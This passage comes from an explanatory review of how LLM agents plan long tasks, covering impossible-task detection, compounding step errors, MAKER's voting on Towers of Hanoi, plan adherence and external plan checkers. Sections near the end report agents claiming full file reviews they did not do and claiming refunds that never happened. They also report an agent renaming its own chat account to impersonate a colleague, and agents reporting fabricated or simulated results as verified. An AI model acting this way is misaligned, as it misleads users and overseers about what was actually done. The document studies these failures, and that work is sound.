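If the traveller has only €700, the correct answer is that no plan exists. Early LLMs almost never gave that answer. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a requirement that conflicted with the rest of the goal. The reasoning model o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. With scrambled names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

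The older models in the prose tests did worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues counted 360 runs on impossible tasks, and the model reported that the task had no solution in only 32 of them (8.9%). More than half of the correct answers from models planning in advance came from a single task, in which a robot had no usable gripper and so could not pick anything up. The models made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task impossible, in 1 run out of 1,440.

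An evaluation needs to count both impossible tasks that a model accepts and possible tasks that it rejects, because a model that rejects everything will catch every impossible task. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of constraint-planning tasks in Bengali, 25.6% are impossible, so a program that always answers "infeasible" scores 25.6%. Seven of the 11 model configurations scored lower than that. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning turned off, answered "infeasible" to 47% of all tasks, almost twice the true share.

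Models that reasoned before answering scored between 80.3% and 98.7%. The best one got at most 1.3% of all tasks wrong, so it must have recognised at least about 95% of the impossible ones. Current reasoning models can therefore be good at recognising impossible tasks, at least on problems of this type.

Recognising impossibility may be a separate skill from choosing valid steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed the answers of small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to 1,040 questions about planning. A statistical model with two abilities fitted the answers best. In it, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

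p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where θ is the model's level of each ability, b is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first ability mostly concerns single steps, such as whether an action is applicable and what it changes. The second concerns whether a state or action can be reached at all. Because the two factors multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. A model with factors of 0.9 and 0.2 would be right only 18% of the time.

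Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to write valid plans but hardly changed the ability to recognize impossible tasks. If this pattern continues, larger models could become much better at planning while still missing many impossible tasks. The high scores on *BANGLAPLAN* suggest that the pattern doesn't hold for every reasoning model, though its tasks are different in kind.

A validator can catch only one of the two mistakes. If an LLM returns a plan for the €700 trip, VAL will reject it at the booking the traveller can't afford. If the LLM wrongly reports that the €900 trip is impossible, VAL has no plan to check. Some planning programs can prove that a task is unsolvable and produce a certificate that another program can verify, but an LLM's claim that no plan exists comes with no such certificate.

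## How do small error rates add up over a long plan?

One failed step can ruin a whole plan, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete far fewer than 99% of its long plans. In the simplest model of this, every step succeeds with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error. A plan of t steps then succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = pᵗ

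With p = 0.99, the three bookings of the conference trip would all succeed 97% of the time. The 13 tool calls in the longer *AGIBenchmark* version would all succeed 88% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest plan that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting pᵗ = s and solving for t gives

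H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the plan an agent can complete at a given success rate. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes that plan ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Even at 99.9% accuracy, though, a user who wants a 99% chance of success can trust the agent for only ten steps, as the last column shows.

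### Carrying out a plan that somebody else wrote

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models fail at long tasks when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed.

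Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The formula gives such a fast decline only if step accuracy is about 95%, so the models' accuracy must have dropped as the runs went on. They remained almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both, which fits the earlier evidence that agents lose track of the state.

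To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured how often the model added the next number correctly at turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, and this happened with larger models too. They call this effect self-conditioning. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be a likely continuation of the text.

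Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at a task instead of continuing a pattern, or because the harness deleted their old reasoning after each turn. Asking models to recheck the previous total gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A booking agent shown only recent turns might no longer have the traveller's budget.

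In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and external feedback did not eliminate the effect. A failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore than an old running total, so the Qwen3 result probably doesn't mean that reasoning protects every agent from its own mistakes.

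In a last test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in a single message and looked for the largest number of words at which the total was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get past six. With it, the differences were large:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
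| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. These figures date from September 2025, and newer models would probably go further. The strongest models in Cheng and Ling's tests, for example, solved 1,200 sliding puzzles without a mistake. But adding numbers from a list involves no choice of action, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

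### Where long tasks depart from the formula

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) lets us compare the formula with agents' actual results. It tests agents in simulated web services, on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, it should have completed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. That figure comes from only 11 simulated services, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but even the lower end is above the prediction.

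Part of the gap arises because the benchmark grades a chain only on its final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so some errors don't affect the score. The other likely reason is that an agent that does well on a service's early subtasks tends to do well on the later ones too.

Suppose an agent makes no errors with nine out of ten services but gets only half its steps right with the tenth. If it uses all ten equally often, its average accuracy is 95% per step. Treating the steps as independent gives a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task. But if each task uses only one service, the agent would complete about 90% of tasks, because all its errors fall on the tasks that use the tenth.

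The same mixing of easy and hard tasks complicates research on how long agents can work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, as pᵗ predicts. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

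Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. The same curve can arise when the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks, or even when it rises within each task. To measure risk within a task, Zhao gave models a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference on those steps had to come from their being part of a longer task.

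In one experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. A step's accuracy can therefore vary with the length of the task, and a value of p measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones.

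Some tasks also have a breaking point, which the formula pᵗ doesn't predict. Under the formula, success falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the researchers added subtasks, success at first held steady or declined gradually, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and after more subtasks with databases. The added subtasks also brought extra conditions to remember, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of complexity. Newer models may also complete more subtasks before success drops.

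The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the length of plan it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Failed repairs make success less likely because they add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80, so the length of a run depends partly on its errors.

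Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They cite a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. Users can learn little from an average error rate about which kind of run they will get. The formula is still useful as a first estimate and as a warning about long plans, but errors can do more or less damage than it predicts.

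### A million steps without an error

If an agent's own record can mislead it, one remedy is to give each step to a fresh call of the model that sees almost none of that record. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues described a system called MAKER that does this and also takes a vote on every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a three-peg puzzle in which the player has to move a stack of disks to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

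With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

Each call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three matching answers settle the step. If the first three answers split two to one, the leading answer needs two more votes in a row to win by four to one. The winning position then goes into the prompt for the next step.

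Suppose that each call is right with probability p, that calls err independently, and that all the wrong calls agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins a step with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the whole task of t steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power t. For p = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of completing every step |
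|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a four-vote lead takes about 4.1 calls per step on average, or 4.3 million calls in all. At this accuracy, each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote in the lead. The expected number of calls for a task of t steps therefore grows in proportion to t · ln(t), only slightly faster than the length of the task.

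This depends on splitting the task into single steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times as high, because a call would rarely get every move right and the correct answer would take very long to collect enough votes.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate on a sample of steps and found that a lead of three votes would be enough. They also excluded from the vote any answer that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that there were fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which is when voting is most likely to pick a wrong answer.

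Even so, the errors weren't fully independent. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting before the correct answer won. In some calls, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce have the same move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the wrong votes.

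### What the vote leaves open

The prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The model therefore didn't have to work out how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this strategy to separate execution from finding a strategy, and they note that models often suggest the same one themselves. The result shows that a fairly weak model can carry out a very long plan when each step is small, the rule for choosing it is known, and the prompt contains all the relevant state.

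In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to break the multiplication of two large numbers into simpler problems, and other model calls voted on both the proposed decompositions and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has well-known decompositions. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

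Voting also works only if the model is usually right. If a call has only a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong calls agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of four lowers it to 16%. *DIANOIA* (2026) describes the same problem with majority votes, and a second problem when correct answers can take different forms. On a set of programming problems, choosing among five answers by vote improved accuracy by only two percentage points. A travel agent would often have the second problem, since three calls might propose three different acceptable flights.

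Agreement also doesn't always mean an answer is right. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested questions in which a document gives a familiar word a special meaning. Models that hadn't seen the definition often repeated the same wrong answer, and the repetition didn't reliably reveal the error. If a hotel defines "weekend" as Thursday to Saturday and the prompt omits this, every vote may be for the wrong nights.

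*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models such cases by adding a failure that affects all the voters at once. Suppose nine voters are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million questions. But if a shared failure makes each voter wrong 90% of the time on one question in 1,000, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 questions. Adding voters would not lower that rate, and a million-step task would contain about 1,000 wrong steps.

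Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the running total helped only marginally. Each vote was produced without reasoning first, from a prompt that included the record of earlier turns and any mistakes in it. MAKER gave each call only the current position and the previous move, so part of its success probably comes from leaving the full history out of the prompt rather than from voting.

For the conference trip, a similar system would have to vote on proposed bookings and make only the winning one, since three calls that each booked a flight would leave the traveller with three tickets. Voting could catch an occasional slip, such as a taxi request with no address, but not a fare that had changed since the search, because every vote would be based on the same old price.

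A 99% chance of success also differs in kind from a plan guarantee, because it depends on an estimate of p from a sample of steps and on the assumption that errors are nearly independent. Step 10,241 shows that some steps can be much harder than the sample suggests. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) accordingly classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a deterministic check. Meyerson and colleagues could confirm that the run was perfect because they already knew the correct move at every step. A program that checks moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected the wrong move at step 10,241, however many votes that move received, because disk 13 cannot go on top of disk 2.

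## Do agents follow their own plans and notice when they go wrong?

In the million-step puzzle, a program gave the model one move at a time, so the model could not abandon its strategy. Most plan-first agents can deviate from their plan, because it is only text in the prompt.

### A plan in the prompt and a plan in the program

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues measured how much it matters that agents are free to depart from their plans. They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B) on simulated housework (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). In one condition, the model wrote a plan, which was kept in its prompt during an ordinary ReAct loop. In another, a program managed the plan and chose which part the model worked on next.

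For the runs with the plan only in the prompt, a checking program compared the plan with the actions. It counted the order as kept if every step it could match appeared in the declared sequence, with any number of other actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
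| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The formula pᵗ predicts some decline for longer plans. On ALFWorld, the share of plans followed would fall from 37–50% at four or five steps to roughly 13–25% at nine, but the agents followed almost no plans of that length. They may have reached the action limit before finishing some of the long plans.

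The shares are approximate, because two people who read 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly on in which runs the agent had followed its plan (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The checking program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Enforcement often raised success, though by very different amounts. The researchers built four programs, one for each kind of plan. The predefined program carries out a complete plan without changing it, and the sequential one revises the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical program splits the task into subgoals for separate workers. The search program tries several plans from start to finish and has a judge pick the best run. DeepSeek-V4 completed these shares of the tasks:

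| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Enforced, model chose the kind | Enforced, best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |

The largest gains, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, therefore depend on knowing which kind of plan works best on each benchmark. Keeping steps in order accounts for only part of these gains, since the predefined program, which enforces the order and adds little else, reached only 56% on ALFWorld. Search has the advantage of several attempts, but when ReAct also got three attempts and the same judge, search still did better on ALFWorld by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

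Models were poor at choosing which kind of plan to use. Oota and colleagues found that the models' choices did not reliably do better than a policy that ignored the task and picked each kind equally often. Showing DeepSeek-V4 examples of tasks paired with suitable kinds of plan raised its success on ALFWorld from 66% to 81% in one setting, but the gains on the other benchmarks were at most about five points.

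It isn't clear how much choosing better for each task would help. Picking the right kind every time would have brought DeepSeek-V4 to 95% on ALFWorld, but on three benchmarks, three attempts with the best single kind did about as well as a perfect choice for each task. A developer may gain more by testing all four kinds on a sample of tasks and using the best one throughout. The best kind also differs between models. On ALFWorld, it was search for DeepSeek-V4 and hierarchical for Gemma.

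Reading the plans would also have been a poor way to choose. Another LLM scored the ALFWorld plans for quality, and the correlation between a plan's score and its success was never above 0.18.

### When it is right to depart from a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standard instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They scored how closely each run followed its instructed plan with

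PC = (coverage · order · fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest share of planned phases that first appear in the planned order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent performs phases that weren't planned.

Such a score can be the same for a harmless change of order and one that makes the run fail. Suppose the plan for the conference trip is "flight, hotel, taxi". If the agent books the hotel, then the flight, then the taxi, coverage and fidelity are 1, order is 2/3, and the score is 0.87. This run succeeds because the order of the flight and hotel doesn't matter. If the agent books the flight, then the taxi, then the hotel, the score is also 0.87, but the run fails at the taxi. Some of the departures that lower the rate of plan-keeping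 are therefore harmless.

Departing from the plan can help. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, probably because the bug report already made the location clear, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. All four models solved fewer tasks overall without a plan, but in 31 cases a model consistently solved a task without the plan that it didn't solve with it. In the cases Liu and colleagues read, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing its patch without success.

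A poor plan could also be worse than no plan. For example, removing the validation phase led GPT-5 mini to submit wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught. Repeating the standard plan in the prompt every five steps raised success for all four models, which fits the idea that a plan influences agents less as the prompt fills up. The models are older than the best current ones, and some may have been trained on solutions to these public tasks.

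### When to keep a plan and when to replan

A plan often has to rely on facts the agent hasn't seen yet. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling this. In one test, an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as the connections it has observed. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when it walks into a wall.

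The aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of the tasks. Without hints about the layout, the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts and saved few calls to the model. With hints such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8", they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents but still had more failed attempts. The conservative agents never received the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much the hints might have helped them.

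In some versions, the LLM wrote a PDDL description of the building and a classical planner found the route. The aggressive LLMs often entered hints in that description as facts, especially hints with high percentages. This did little harm in these tests because the hints were accurate. If a hint were wrong in a real task, the planner would return a plan based on a description that doesn't match the building.

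Huang and colleagues recommend committing early when the agent has reliable prior knowledge and failures are cheap, and planning conservatively when failures are costly or the agent knows little. The trade-off can be written as a comparison. If committing early saves n model calls at a price c and causes m extra failures at a price d, it pays when

n · c > m · d

Suppose committing early saves the travel agent four calls at €0.05 each, or €0.20. That is probably worthwhile if the only extra failure it causes is a hotel search that returns nothing. It isn't worthwhile if the agent books a flight, finds the conference hotel full, and has to cancel the flight at a cost of €30, so the agent should check the hotel before buying the ticket.

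An agent can also change its approach during a run. A hybrid version planned aggressively until it had failed a set number of times, then planned conservatively. When the LLM wrote the plan directly, this reduced failures while using nearly as few calls as the fully aggressive version. However, switching this way only works when the agent can detect its failures, as it could in these simulators, where an impossible action returned an error and changed nothing.

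### Errors that the record already contradicts

Wang and colleagues pointed out that failed repairs can lengthen a run. They also traced where failures begin in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required searching the web or using tools. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the point where it became visible, and any evidence against it that appeared between those two points.

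The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42% of the runs, a fabrication in 26%, and a misread or forgotten observation in 11%. In one fabrication, an agent passed a placeholder instead of a real access key to a tool, which then reported success.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these 68 runs. In 60 (88%), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent mentioned it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

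Replanning rarely helped. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34, usually by retrying or writing a new plan. No response fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind the problem, though four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form. If the travel agent wrongly believes that the conference starts on Tuesday, a new plan may choose a different airline and still book the wrong day.

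These figures need some caution. An LLM, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with it. In the 88 runs where they could compare Claude's choice of step with an earlier human label for the decisive mistake, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time, although the two labels mark slightly different things. The sample also contains only failed runs, and an agent that noticed and fixed its error would often have succeeded, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Evidence is also easier to recognise for a reader who already knows that the run failed.

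Another case, outside the 95 runs, comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. According to Wang and colleagues, who followed the log of the run, the agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner, then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

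For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. *TheAgentCompany* describes the trick slightly differently, as renaming another user, and calls it a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. Every action in the log was executable. The chat system let an administrator rename an account, and the message reached somebody. The agent had evidence of its mistake in two observations that showed what it had done, but it never went back to check whom it had asked.

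### False reports of completion

An agent that overlooks an error may still report that the work is finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with tasks the agents could have completed. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check the security of a billing service or to vet mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped their reviews. All the files fitted into each model's context window.

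A program then compared the report with the log. It counted a file as opened if the agent, or a helper agent working for it, had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge read the reports from those incomplete runs and found that 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review and another 27.5% left the gap out. Only 19.6% admitted it. The pattern varied between models:

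| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: left the gap out | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Making agents delegate to helpers led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete hid the gap, depending on the model.

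The rates don't apply to every task, because the researchers made the sets of files demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They suggest an explanation similar to the argument that grading rewards guessing. If a grader sees only the final report, training rewards a convincing one whether or not the agent did the work, and claiming to have finished a tedious task takes much less work than finishing it. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI has reported reducing false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

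Customer service tests better show how often a user would receive a false report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families in simulated airline, retail and telecom support. A run counted as a false success if the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, but the database was not in the required state at the end. False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and about 48% in retail. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose written reasoning tended to contain justifications for the claim instead of checks on it.

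How much a report of success is worth also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let s be the agent's success rate and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it reports every real success, the probability that a reported success is real is

s / (s + (1 − s) · f)

In Advani's airline and retail runs together, agents succeeded about 78% of the time and reported success in about 47% of their failures, so a report of success was right about 88% of the time. If the same agents attempted harder tasks and succeeded only 30% of the time, but still reported the same share of failures as successes, fewer than half of their reports of success would be true. These reports are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where users most need to know the outcome.

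A second LLM is not much help in detecting false successes if it only reads the conversation. Advani tested five LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. The best ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though some judges also received the full task specification in one test. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen, but when it flagged a tenth of the runs, half of those were false alarms.

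Sometimes no agent writes the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed its own "final answer".

False successes were much rarer in the telecom tasks, at 3% of failures, and in those tasks the simulated customer could also check the state of the device or account. This is only one domain, and other differences may explain part of the gap. But a customer who can see that the phone still has no signal doesn't have to rely on the agent's message. A traveller can likewise ask the airline, hotel and taxi firm whether the bookings exist.

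## Can a planner or checker outside the model guarantee a plan?

A traveller who asks the airline whether a ticket exists can discover a mistake only after the agent has acted. A program can also check a plan before the agent carries it out. Researchers have combined LLMs with such programs in several ways. Most of the resulting guarantees apply to a formal description of the task, so their value depends largely on who writes that description and how well it matches what the user wants.

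### Generate and check

The simplest design leaves the planning to the LLM and uses a separate program to reject bad plans. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The LLM receives the task and writes a plan.
2. A checker such as VAL runs the plan against the transition model.
3. If the plan is valid, the loop returns it. Otherwise, the checker's reason goes into the prompt and the LLM writes another plan.
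4. After a set number of attempts, the loop returns no plan.

If the checker is sound, every plan the loop returns is valid under the transition model, however badly the LLM plans. The LLM's ability affects only how often the loop returns something. If each attempt is valid with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a plan within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%. The loop isn't complete, because an empty result can mean either that no plan exists or that the LLM never found one.

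Suppose that the transition model for the €900 conference trip lists two flights, one at €420 and one at €600. The loop might run like this:

| Attempt | Plan | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight (€600), taxi, hotel | Rejected at step 2: the taxi booking needs a room |
| 2 | Flight (€600), hotel, taxi | Rejected at step 2: the hotel costs €360 and €300 remains |
| 3 | Flight (€420), hotel, taxi | Valid, with €80 left |

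The checker stops at the first failure, so it didn't report the cost problem in its first rejection. Its second rejection left several possible repairs, such as a cheaper flight or hotel, and the LLM picked one. The agent books nothing until the third plan passes, whereas an agent that made the same mistakes while booking would already have bought a €600 ticket.

### When the model criticises its own plan

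In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), an LLM was a less reliable plan checker than VAL, an external checker. The planning LLM solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld tasks when an LLM reviewed its plans, and 88 when VAL did. The LLM reviewer passed many invalid plans, and its reviews barely improved results over no review.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) divides self-critique into judging the answer, explaining what is wrong, and using the explanation. LLMs did all three poorly on hard problems, and the combined errors often made the result worse than the first guess. With a sound checker, the explanation wasn't necessary, because the LLM could guess many times while the checker picked out a correct answer.

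Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with models from October 2024. Their prompt tells the LLM to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test whether they hold, and write out the state that follows. The LLM then revises the plan, for up to ten rounds. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, these shares of the final plans were valid:

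| Tasks | No critique | Self-critique | Feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Blocksworld with changed names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

The detailed instructions account for most of the gain. In a separate test on 1,000 Blocksworld tasks, the full instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%, while a prompt that asked the LLM only to reason about the plan and give a verdict raised it to 57.5%. Self-critique therefore seems to work when the LLM checks the plan as a validator would, writing down each state as it goes.

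Approving an invalid plan was still the most common error. Voting among five critiques raised success on the smallest Blocksworld tasks to 89.3%, which leaves about one in nine returned plans invalid, and the user can't tell which ones. Newer models probably catch more of their errors, but their approval is still a judgement that can be wrong.

A checker can also improve an LLM's plans when it is used only on practice problems beforehand. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, ran a simulator on an LLM's practice plans, found the first invalid step in each, and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. After 60 practice problems, DeepSeek V3 wrote valid routes across a small grid in 89% of tests, compared with 51% when it refined its own plans. The simulator doesn't check plans written after the practice stage, so it can't reject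 the invalid routes in the other 11% of tests.

### Translate and solve

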